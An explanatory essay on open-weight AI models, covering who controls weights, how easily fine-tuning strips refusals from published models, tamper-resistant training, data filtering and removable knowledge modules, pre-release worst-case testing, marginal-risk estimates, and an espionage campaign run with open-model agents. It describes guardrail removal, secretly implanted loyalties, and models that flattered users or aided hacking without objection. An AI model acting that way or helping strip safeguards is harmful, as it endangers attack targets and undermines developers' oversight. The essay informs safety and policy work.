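# Open-weight AI models and who should control model weights without guardrails

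## What are unguarded model weights, and what does it mean to control them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a fairly short program that lays out a long chain of calculations, and on weights that supply the numbers for those calculations. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. The programs differ little from one model to the next, so what a model can do, such as translate Finnish or find a security hole in a web server, depends mostly on its weights.

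Model weights are stored as a file, often a very big one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the requirements for running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000 in early 2025, not including servers. People who can't afford that can rent machines, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, which causes most of the difficulty in controlling weights.

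Whoever has the file can also change it. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behavior. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

### Open weights, open source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. Ordinary software starts as source code, instructions that one programmer writes and another can read and edit. Nobody wrote the weights of an AI model, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, therefore had to address what the equivalent of source code would be, meaning the form in which a developer would want an AI system in order to modify it.

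To meet their standard, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most famous "open" models don't meet this standard. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive license and come with the code to run them but not the code used to train them. People who download such a model get the trained weights but not everything they would need to repeat the training.

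The weights are enough for someone who wants to run the model or adapt it to a new purpose, so the missing data and code hardly matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the release of weights alone as an open release.

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, but how much access outsiders get varies. At one extreme, nobody outside the company can use the model. More commonly, people use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. This gives the customer a version that behaves differently, but its weights never leave the developer's machines.

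Developers can release a closed model's weights at any time, but they cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but every existing copy would have kept working.

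### Where the guardrails sit

Guardrails are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse requests for, say, a nerve agent recipe, and this tendency to refuse is copied along with the weights. Others are part of the service that the developer runs on its own servers, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff and software that watch for abuse, identity checks, and account bans. These don't come with a copy of the weights.

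Users often cannot tell which layer produced a refusal. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has important safeguards in its outer layer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the service passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of having Fable 5 answer them. The older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the risky ones. Both the routing system and the older model are separate from Fable 5's weights.

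Once outsiders hold the weights, the outer layer becomes optional. A developer can publish filters along with the model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running it can easily switch them off. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that open-weight models often arrive as bare files and that the organization running them has to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle. The inner layer is part of the file, though a holder can try to remove it with further training.

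A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is different from adding guardrails, because the model fails to help for lack of knowledge, and removing guardrails does not by itself supply that knowledge.

### How an unguarded model comes about

An unguarded model is one that runs without effective guardrails, either because nobody added them or because someone switched them off or removed them. Suppose a company has trained a hypothetical model called Heron. It is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company has taught it to refuse requests that look criminal.

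The company has probably made an unguarded version of Heron itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes experimenting with a "helpful-only" model, a version that complies with every request, including harmful ones, as normal practice for AI developers. Developers use these versions for testing and research and do not offer them to the public.

If the company publishes Heron's weights, outsiders can also make an unguarded version. They can download the ordinary, guarded version, run it without the filters, fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and perhaps upload the result for others.

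A hacker, a foreign intelligence service or a disgruntled employee could also copy Heron's weights without the company's permission. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centers could withstand the most capable attackers. A thief who took the guarded version would escape the filters immediately but would still have to get past the trained refusals, which the helpful-only version doesn't have.

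The weights in these files would not be identical, and removing the guardrails clumsily may make the model less capable. But to a user the models could be equivalent, with all of Heron's abilities and no refusals. Knowing where an unguarded model came from mainly helps us work out who has it, how many holders there are, and whether anyone can take it back.

### What "control" covers

People on different sides of this debate use the word "control" for different things. Microsoft published an industry letter that lists "greater control" for customers among the benefits of open weights. It means that a business can adapt a model to its own needs and run it wherever it wants, without depending on a single supplier. When Tse and colleagues write about a developer's control, they mean the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. A company that publishes weights gives its customers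 control in Microsoft's sense by giving up its own in the other. (The phrase "loss of control", common in AI safety, means something else again: a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it.)

The word runs together at least five rights.

- Owning the weights is a legal position. The owner can license them, sell them and sue people who break the terms.
- Holding a copy is a physical one. The holder can run the model without asking anybody and without anybody watching.
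- Querying means sending the model requests and getting answers. For most purposes, good or bad, this is all a person needs.
- Changing the model covers fine-tuning it, adding or removing guardrails, and also tampering with it. Someone with this right could train in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group.
- Deciding who else may do any of this includes the power to cut people off.

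A person can have some of these rights without the others. A paying customer can query Heron without having a copy, a thief can have a copy without owning the model, and a security engineer might guard the file without ever being allowed to query the model. Much of the argument is about copies because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can query the model, change it and pass it on, whoever legally owns it.

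### Heron in five pairs of hands

Suppose the company publishes the weights, so the public holds them. Anyone with the hardware can now run Heron, alter it and share the altered version. The company is still the owner, and its license may forbid criminal use, but a license only works against people whom a court can find and who care about being sued. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most people go to download models, can take down a dangerous variant. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. Takedowns don't affect copies that people have already saved, however, so nobody can control who uses Heron.

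If the developer instead keeps the weights to itself, it has all five rights, and everyone else can at most query the guarded version. The developer can log requests, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model overnight. It may also have the helpful-only version on its servers, so an unguarded Heron could exist in the developer's hands even if the weights are never released.

The developer might next decide that some outsiders need more than the guarded version. A company that protects power stations wants to know how an attacker would break in, so a version of Heron that refuses to discuss break-ins is of little use to it. Under vetted access, outsiders approved by the developer or a government may use a less guarded model. They can query it, usually without getting a copy, and the developer can end their access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a real example, in which Claude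 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that for now only certain US organizations can get it. Vetted access can involve loosening some safeguards, as with Mythos, or removing all of them.

The developer, treated so far as a single holder, is made up of employees who use the model. Stix and colleagues suggest that access to an internal model could extend to the whole company, to selected teams, or only to a few individuals such as the chief executive and the board. With tiered employee access, staff have different rights. A tester could put any question to the helpful-only Heron but not copy it, while a researcher could retrain it. Small permissions can matter a good deal. Stix and colleagues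 give the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every user's request. An employee who could rewrite it could tell the model always to act in that employee's interest.

A government can hold almost any of these positions. It may be another approved customer. It may demand Heron before anyone else gets it, or order the company to keep it from others. Both are forms of soft nationalization, in which the state controls a private developer through contracts, orders and rules without owning it. Or the government may own the model outright, in which case it holds all five rights and the question about employees applies to officials instead.

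### Two dangers

One way to judge these arrangements is by the danger of misuse, meaning that people use the model to harm others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and biological and chemical weapons among its concerns. If a million people have an unguarded Heron, a handful of willing attackers may be enough to cause harm, whatever the rest are like. But the fair measure of a release is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If last year's model would have written the same malicious program, Heron has added little. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase.

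The other danger is concentration of power, in which a few people use the model to control an economy or a state in a way nobody else can check. This danger depends on exclusive access, where only a few people can use a capability that no one else can match. Those people may be the model's lawful owners or the lawful government, not only thieves or terrorists. The open-closed gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The longer the gap, the less a published model does to end exclusive access.

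Measures that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. Suppose that only six executives can use the unguarded Heron. A criminal cannot use it without stealing it, but neither can a competitor, a newspaper, an opposition party or a small country's defense ministry, any of which might notice what the six were doing or stand up to them. If the company publishes the weights, the six lose the advantage that Heron gave them, but the criminal gets Heron too. According to Tse and colleagues, open release spreads capability beyond a small set of powerful countries and companies, but also to people who will strip out the safeguards.

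The trade-off need not be one for one. If a single foreign intelligence service steals Heron, there are more dangerous users, but hardly anyone else gains the means to resist them. Because the five rights can be held separately, a developer can let millions of people query Heron while keeping the weights to itself. This spreads use widely and makes misuse easier to catch, but the developer can still cut off every user.

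## Do guardrails survive once weights are published?

Guardrails mostly don't survive once weights are published. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and can often remove its trained refusals in minutes for almost no money. The safeguard that has held up best is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less dangerous information once it stops refusing. Even that has worked only for some kinds of knowledge, on fairly small models, against attackers with modest budgets.

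Filters and monitoring are the first guardrails lost, because they run on the developer's servers. A downloaded model can run on a laptop with no internet connection, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, so its developer doesn't know what people are asking it. Toh and Jain (2026) add in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can't investigate abuse of that copy or update its safeguards.

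### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusals are stored in a model's weights, but users can remove them after the weights are published. A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers teach it to refuse afterwards, in a much shorter stage. This changes how the model responds to a question about nerve agents but leaves the chemistry it has learned more or less intact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals as a layer of behavior on top of knowledge the model still has. Someone who removes them therefore only has to reverse a small, late change, without teaching the model anything new.

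In an early study that Toh and Jain review, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, with less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training examples could weaken a model's refusals, so a company adapting a model to its own paperwork may damage the guardrails unintentionally.

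Those researchers were specialists. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's report that the job used to take a senior employee at a leading lab, and that now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. Automated tools can finish in a few minutes. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose guardrails people had removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure leaves out models that people stripped in other ways. On the other hand, it counts files and not users, and many of the files are probably variants of the same few originals. OpenAI's gpt-oss alone has hundreds of stripped versions, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

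Removing guardrails still worked in late 2026. *Cleave* (2026), a paper from November, reports tests on five open-weight models. On one of them, GLM-320B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by about 56 percentage points across seven benchmarks, and the model kept its general abilities. In longer conversations, its refusal rate fell from an already low 9.4% of turns to 1.6%. Of two rival techniques, one added less than six points, and the other left two of the models almost unable to solve school math problems. So a given tool may fail on a given model, and an amateur may have to wait for a better one, though so far the wait has not been long.

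*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the ease of removing guardrails is a poor reason to single out open weights. It cites an experiment in which researchers broke the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. On this view, rules against publishing weights don't address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. The paper is right that a closed model's guardrails can also be removed if its developer sells fine-tuning. But as Toh and Jain note, a provider can detect this attack on its service and revoke the customer's access, and nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

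### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have developed several kinds of tamper-resistant training, which aim to make safeguards such as refusals hard to remove through later fine-tuning. A well-known related method is circuit breaking, in which the developer trains the model further so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity, while ordinary text still does. If this works, the model can't use its knowledge of the harmful subject, even when it doesn't refuse to answer.

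Researchers measure resistance to tampering in fine-tuning steps. Each step runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier tamper-resistant methods and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps, sometimes far fewer. The team left one prominent method out of its own experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and because other teams had found that it failed to stop fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

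Researchers tested a safeguard called circuit breaking by fine-tuning the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The text contained no dangerous biology, but the protection quickly stopped working. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, attributes the failure to a habit of borrowing safeguards designed for closed models. It says people can bypass these safeguards by fine-tuning, "even accidentally".

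Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them onerous. That would still be useful, because few people would bother if it cost nearly as much as training a new model. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning cost far less than that.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be harder to make harmful. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on a full set of documents and some on a set filtered to remove that text.

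The filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms linked to biological threats and kept more than 90% of documents because they contained too few of these terms. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, then judged the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents, much of it harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

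To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The exam was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% right. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, and their general abilities did not suffer.

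The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. They estimated that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

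This is the best evidence that any safeguard can survive publication, but it has limits. One is that a filtered model can still use knowledge that someone supplies. When the researchers put a paper's abstract before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the information by searching, the model adds little. That is a fair reply for a weak model, but it is less convincing for a strong one, which might explain papers that a novice could find but not understand.

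The attacks were also limited in compute, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips. This was more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried, but a determined hobbyist could do as much, and a well-funded group could do much more.

Filtering can also fail. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because gpt-oss was still trained on a lot of biology. But a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data is of little use without details of what it removed and how it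 checked.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific or technical domain. It works less well against general tendencies, such as toxicity, and on very narrow topics. Hacking may be the hardest case. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so Heron's developer could not filter out material about security holes and still have a useful product.

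### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also leaves every user with a model that lacks the removed knowledge, including a laboratory trying to make a vaccine. To serve the laboratory as well, a developer would have to train a second model on the full data, which is extremely expensive for frontier models. Roland and colleagues, most of them at the technology company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, propose a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for getting both versions from one training run.

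Before training starts, the developer adds a small module of extra weights to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject. General text trains the general weights in the usual way. When a virology paper comes up in training, the general weights and the virology module work together to predict its words. The module always updates, but the general weights update only some of the time, at a rate the developer sets. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mainly in the module, and deleting the module removes most of that knowledge. One training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model, because each module can be kept or deleted. A developer could publish the weights with every module deleted and keep the complete model for approved users.

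Roland and colleagues score the results with a "compute ratio". If an ordinary model trained on everything needs 60% of its training to match a GRAM model's final accuracy at predicting virology text, the GRAM model has a compute ratio of 0.6 for virology. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for the subjects it keeps and a low ratio for the subjects it deletes.

Researchers first tested a tiny model trained on children's stories, each labeled by topic. The model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module stayed in place and 0.61 on one whose module was deleted. A separate model that had never seen that topic scored 0.65, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data. The researchers then tested a model with 800 million weights and four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules again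 worked nearly as well as filtering. An "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, seemed to work until the researchers fine-tuned the model and most of the knowledge returned.

Perhaps the most useful result is that GRAM handles missing labels better than filtering does. Filtering removes only documents that somebody has correctly identified as dangerous, and in practice many are missed. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the filtered model scored 0.85 on subjects that filtering was meant to remove, while GRAM scored 0.60. The researchers suggest, but have not confirmed, that once a module has begun to specialize in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled virology papers.

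A model with a ratio of 0.6 is still some way from ignorant of the deleted subjects, though part of the ratio reflects ordinary grammar and vocabulary that any model learns. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between kept and deleted subjects grew with size, which is encouraging. But a public worried about weapons should care about absolute ability, and Roland and colleagues add that the bigger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

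The attack was also much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many. Roland and colleagues say it represents a limited adversary. They also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also concedes that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two.

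GRAM has to be used from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar operation on a finished model. It applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist partly of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given word. The developer adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and removes them before release. Some of that knowledge stays in the remaining weights, so the developer then applies a light round of unlearning. This would save the cost of a new training run, but unlearning has a poor record of withstanding fine-tuning. How well the method holds up therefore depends heavily on how much hazardous knowledge is left before that last step.

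### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects outsiders to remove its model's guardrails can remove them itself first and test the result. Ordinary safety tests measure only how often the guarded version refuses, and Toh and Jain argue that these results are a poor guide to the altered versions that will follow.

OpenAI carried out the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They then retrained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

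They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did as well as before on general benchmarks. Then they tried to make it more dangerous. For biology, they trained it to research questions with a web browser, and gave it specialist datasets and laboratory protocols with planted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

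They compared the result with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which, in biology, a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The comparison with o3 helps assess how dangerous gpt-oss is in itself, and the one with the Chinese models helps assess its marginal risk.

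The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but trailed it on the others and in cybersecurity. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. It was generally the best of the open-weight models at biology, but not by much. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

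OpenAI retrained only its own model and left the Chinese ones unchanged, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add. The more serious criticisms concern who judged the results and by what standard.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six METR considered most urgent. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but not what score would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's terms limited it to recommending changes the company could make in 14 business days. It had no mandate to consider whether publishing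 the weights was a good idea. Its review also didn't cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that innocently retrains the model and publishes a more capable version.

Petropoulos and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object that the test rests on "a moving target", because it depends on internal rules and nobody outside oversees it. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. (Whether the law should require such tests is a question about who decides on publication.)

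These objections are sound, but they mostly concern leaving the verdict to the developer. The experiment was based on the right assumption, that the refusals would not last. Its weakness is that OpenAI could only test the attacks it knew about in 2025, and people will still have the weights when someone develops a better one.

### No recall

A developer cannot withdraw published weights if a safeguard fails after release. OpenAI withdrew its bad update to GPT-4o, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss. Suppose the developer of Heron publishes the weights, and a year later a student discovers a cheap way to restore knowledge that the developer thought it had removed. The developer can release a corrected version, and conscientious users will switch to it, but people who want the flaw will keep the old file.

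By the time a developer corrects a published model, many copies of the old version will exist. Toh and Jain describe how users compress a model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the result, which other users then modify and upload again. These users don't have to tell the developer, and a correction to the original doesn't reach their copies. Hosting sites can delete the worst versions, but the creator of one popular tool for removing guardrails told Michigan Public that he is already working to keep the tool available if they do.

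A defense that would be adequate for a closed model may be inadequate for an open one. If someone breaks the guardrails on a closed model, the developer can patch them the next day. Developers can't repair copies of published weights that others hold, so the safeguards have to withstand every attack anyone devises for as long as copies exist. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in 2025 is a good result, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will withstand attacks developed later.

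Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment as a partial remedy. The developer first offers the model through an API, watches what goes wrong, and publishes the weights later. This should catch flaws that ordinary users run into, but it is less likely to reveal what people could do with the weights, because nobody outside the developer has them during that stage.

A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore assume that filters, monitoring and refusals will not protect the published model. It can count gaps in the model's knowledge as protection only in fields where its testers have tried hard to fill those gaps and failed, and only against attackers no better equipped than those testers.

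## How much harm can people do with an unguarded open model?

People will run published models without guardrails, so a developer has to estimate how much harm those people could do. The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already poses. In hacking, open models have probably added a fair amount of risk already, mostly by letting skilled attackers go after more targets at once. In biology, the evidence is thinner, but a single successful attack could do far more damage.

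### Marginal risk as a calculation

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

*marginal risk = attackers × (chance of success with the model − chance with the best alternative) × damage per success*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals a year each try to extort money from a hospital by locking its computers. With the best tools they already have, 2% succeed, and with Heron 3% would. Each success costs the hospital $2 million. Criminals using Heron would do $60 million of damage a year, but they would have done $40 million of it anyway, so publishing Heron adds $20 million a year.

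That sum leaves out people who take up crime because Heron makes it easy. If 500 newcomers start attacking hospitals, their chance of success rises from zero to 3%, because they would not have attacked without Heron. They add another $30 million, more than the established criminals add.

The "best alternative" also needs to be chosen carefully, because a developer that wants to publish a model has a reason to pick an impressive one, such as the newest closed model. But a closed model is an alternative only to the extent that criminals can trick it into helping and use it before its developer bans them.

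The calculation is much less certain for biological weapons. Suppose ten people a year want to start a pandemic, Heron raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and a pandemic costs $10 trillion. The release then adds an expected cost of $1 billion a year, far more than the attacks on hospitals. But no experiment could detect such a small change in the odds, and a tenfold error in guessing it would produce a tenfold error in the expected cost.

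Marginal risk can be misleading even when it is measured perfectly, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose six developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the hospital attackers' success rate by one percentage point. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and correctly reports an extra $20 million in damage a year. A regulator that allows anything under $25 million would approve all six, but together they would raise the success rate from 2% to 8% and the yearly damage from $40 million to $160 million. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese open-weight models has the same weakness. As those models become more dangerous, OpenAI can release more dangerous models of its own without appearing to add much risk.

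The sixth developer could reply that holding back its model would have prevented only $20 million of the damage, and that it isn't responsible for the other five releases. That is a fair argument about its own decision, but a government that makes one rule for all six could prevent the whole $120 million increase. The government therefore needs to compare each new model with what attackers could do at some fixed date, as well as with last month's model.

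### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects marginal risk because it is roughly how long a new ability stays behind a developer's guardrails before anyone can download a model that has it. Most estimates in 2026 are between four and seven months.

The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required more than ten years of experience in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of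 difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. No one defended the networks either, so a model that does well there might still fail against a company with a competent security team.

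The gap has narrowed. It was six to ten months in AISI's unpublished tests of open models from most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates how long ago the best closed model had the score that the best open model has now. In May 2026, it estimated the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of three months.

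More recent results put open models slightly further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind as of October 2026. This doesn't prove that the gap has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American government evaluation but was far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

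A gap measured in months can mean a big difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It doesn't claim that open models will make the same jumps on the same schedule. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

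### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw in January, defenders who can use it have until about summer to find and fix such flaws before anyone can download an unguarded model with the same ability.

Some defenders seem to be using the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosed software flaws spiked after Claude Mythos appeared, and suggests that AI is finding them at scale. Developers of open models can also give defenders some time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk. According to Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson, Z.ai warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

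Finding a flaw early doesn't help users much if they have to wait for the repair. Firefox is open source, so a repair appears in its public code before its developer, Mozilla, sends the update to users. Someone who studies the repair can work out what was wrong and attack people who haven't received the update. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 used repairs in this way to develop attacks for six Firefox releases, and that the attacks worked after a single click and cost roughly $1,000 each.

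Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it updates itself. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median delay of 19 days between the public fix and the update, among the fixes it examined. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix the software they run, according to the same study. Four to seven months is probably enough time to protect most people's browsers, but not a hospital with old equipment that staff are afraid to restart.

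### What hackers have done with open models

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American makers of weapons and computer chips. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group ran its attacks with DeepSeek and another commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

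The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used a free program called ARTEX that connects a language model to hacking tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a main AI agent passed work to other agents, which planned and carried out each break-in and kept a shared record of what they learned. If one route into a network failed, they tried another. A human operator typed instructions in Chinese when a decision was needed. At one Greek government body, the operator supplied a list of keys from 2022. The agents used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read officials' email, where they found settings that helped them get into the internal network.

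CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organizations after breaking in. It told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that about 140 had been compromised. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this count includes break-ins for which the company has only moderate confidence. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, estimates in the Vanguard article that a person hacking by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, and that the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

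In the Heron example, each criminal made one attack a year, but Vapor Panda's case suggests that this assumption is wrong. The group had been spying on governments since 2021 and its techniques were familiar, so DeepSeek may not have improved its chances against any one target very much. But DeepSeek let the group attack many more targets, so the calculation should be based on the number of attacks rather than the number of attackers.

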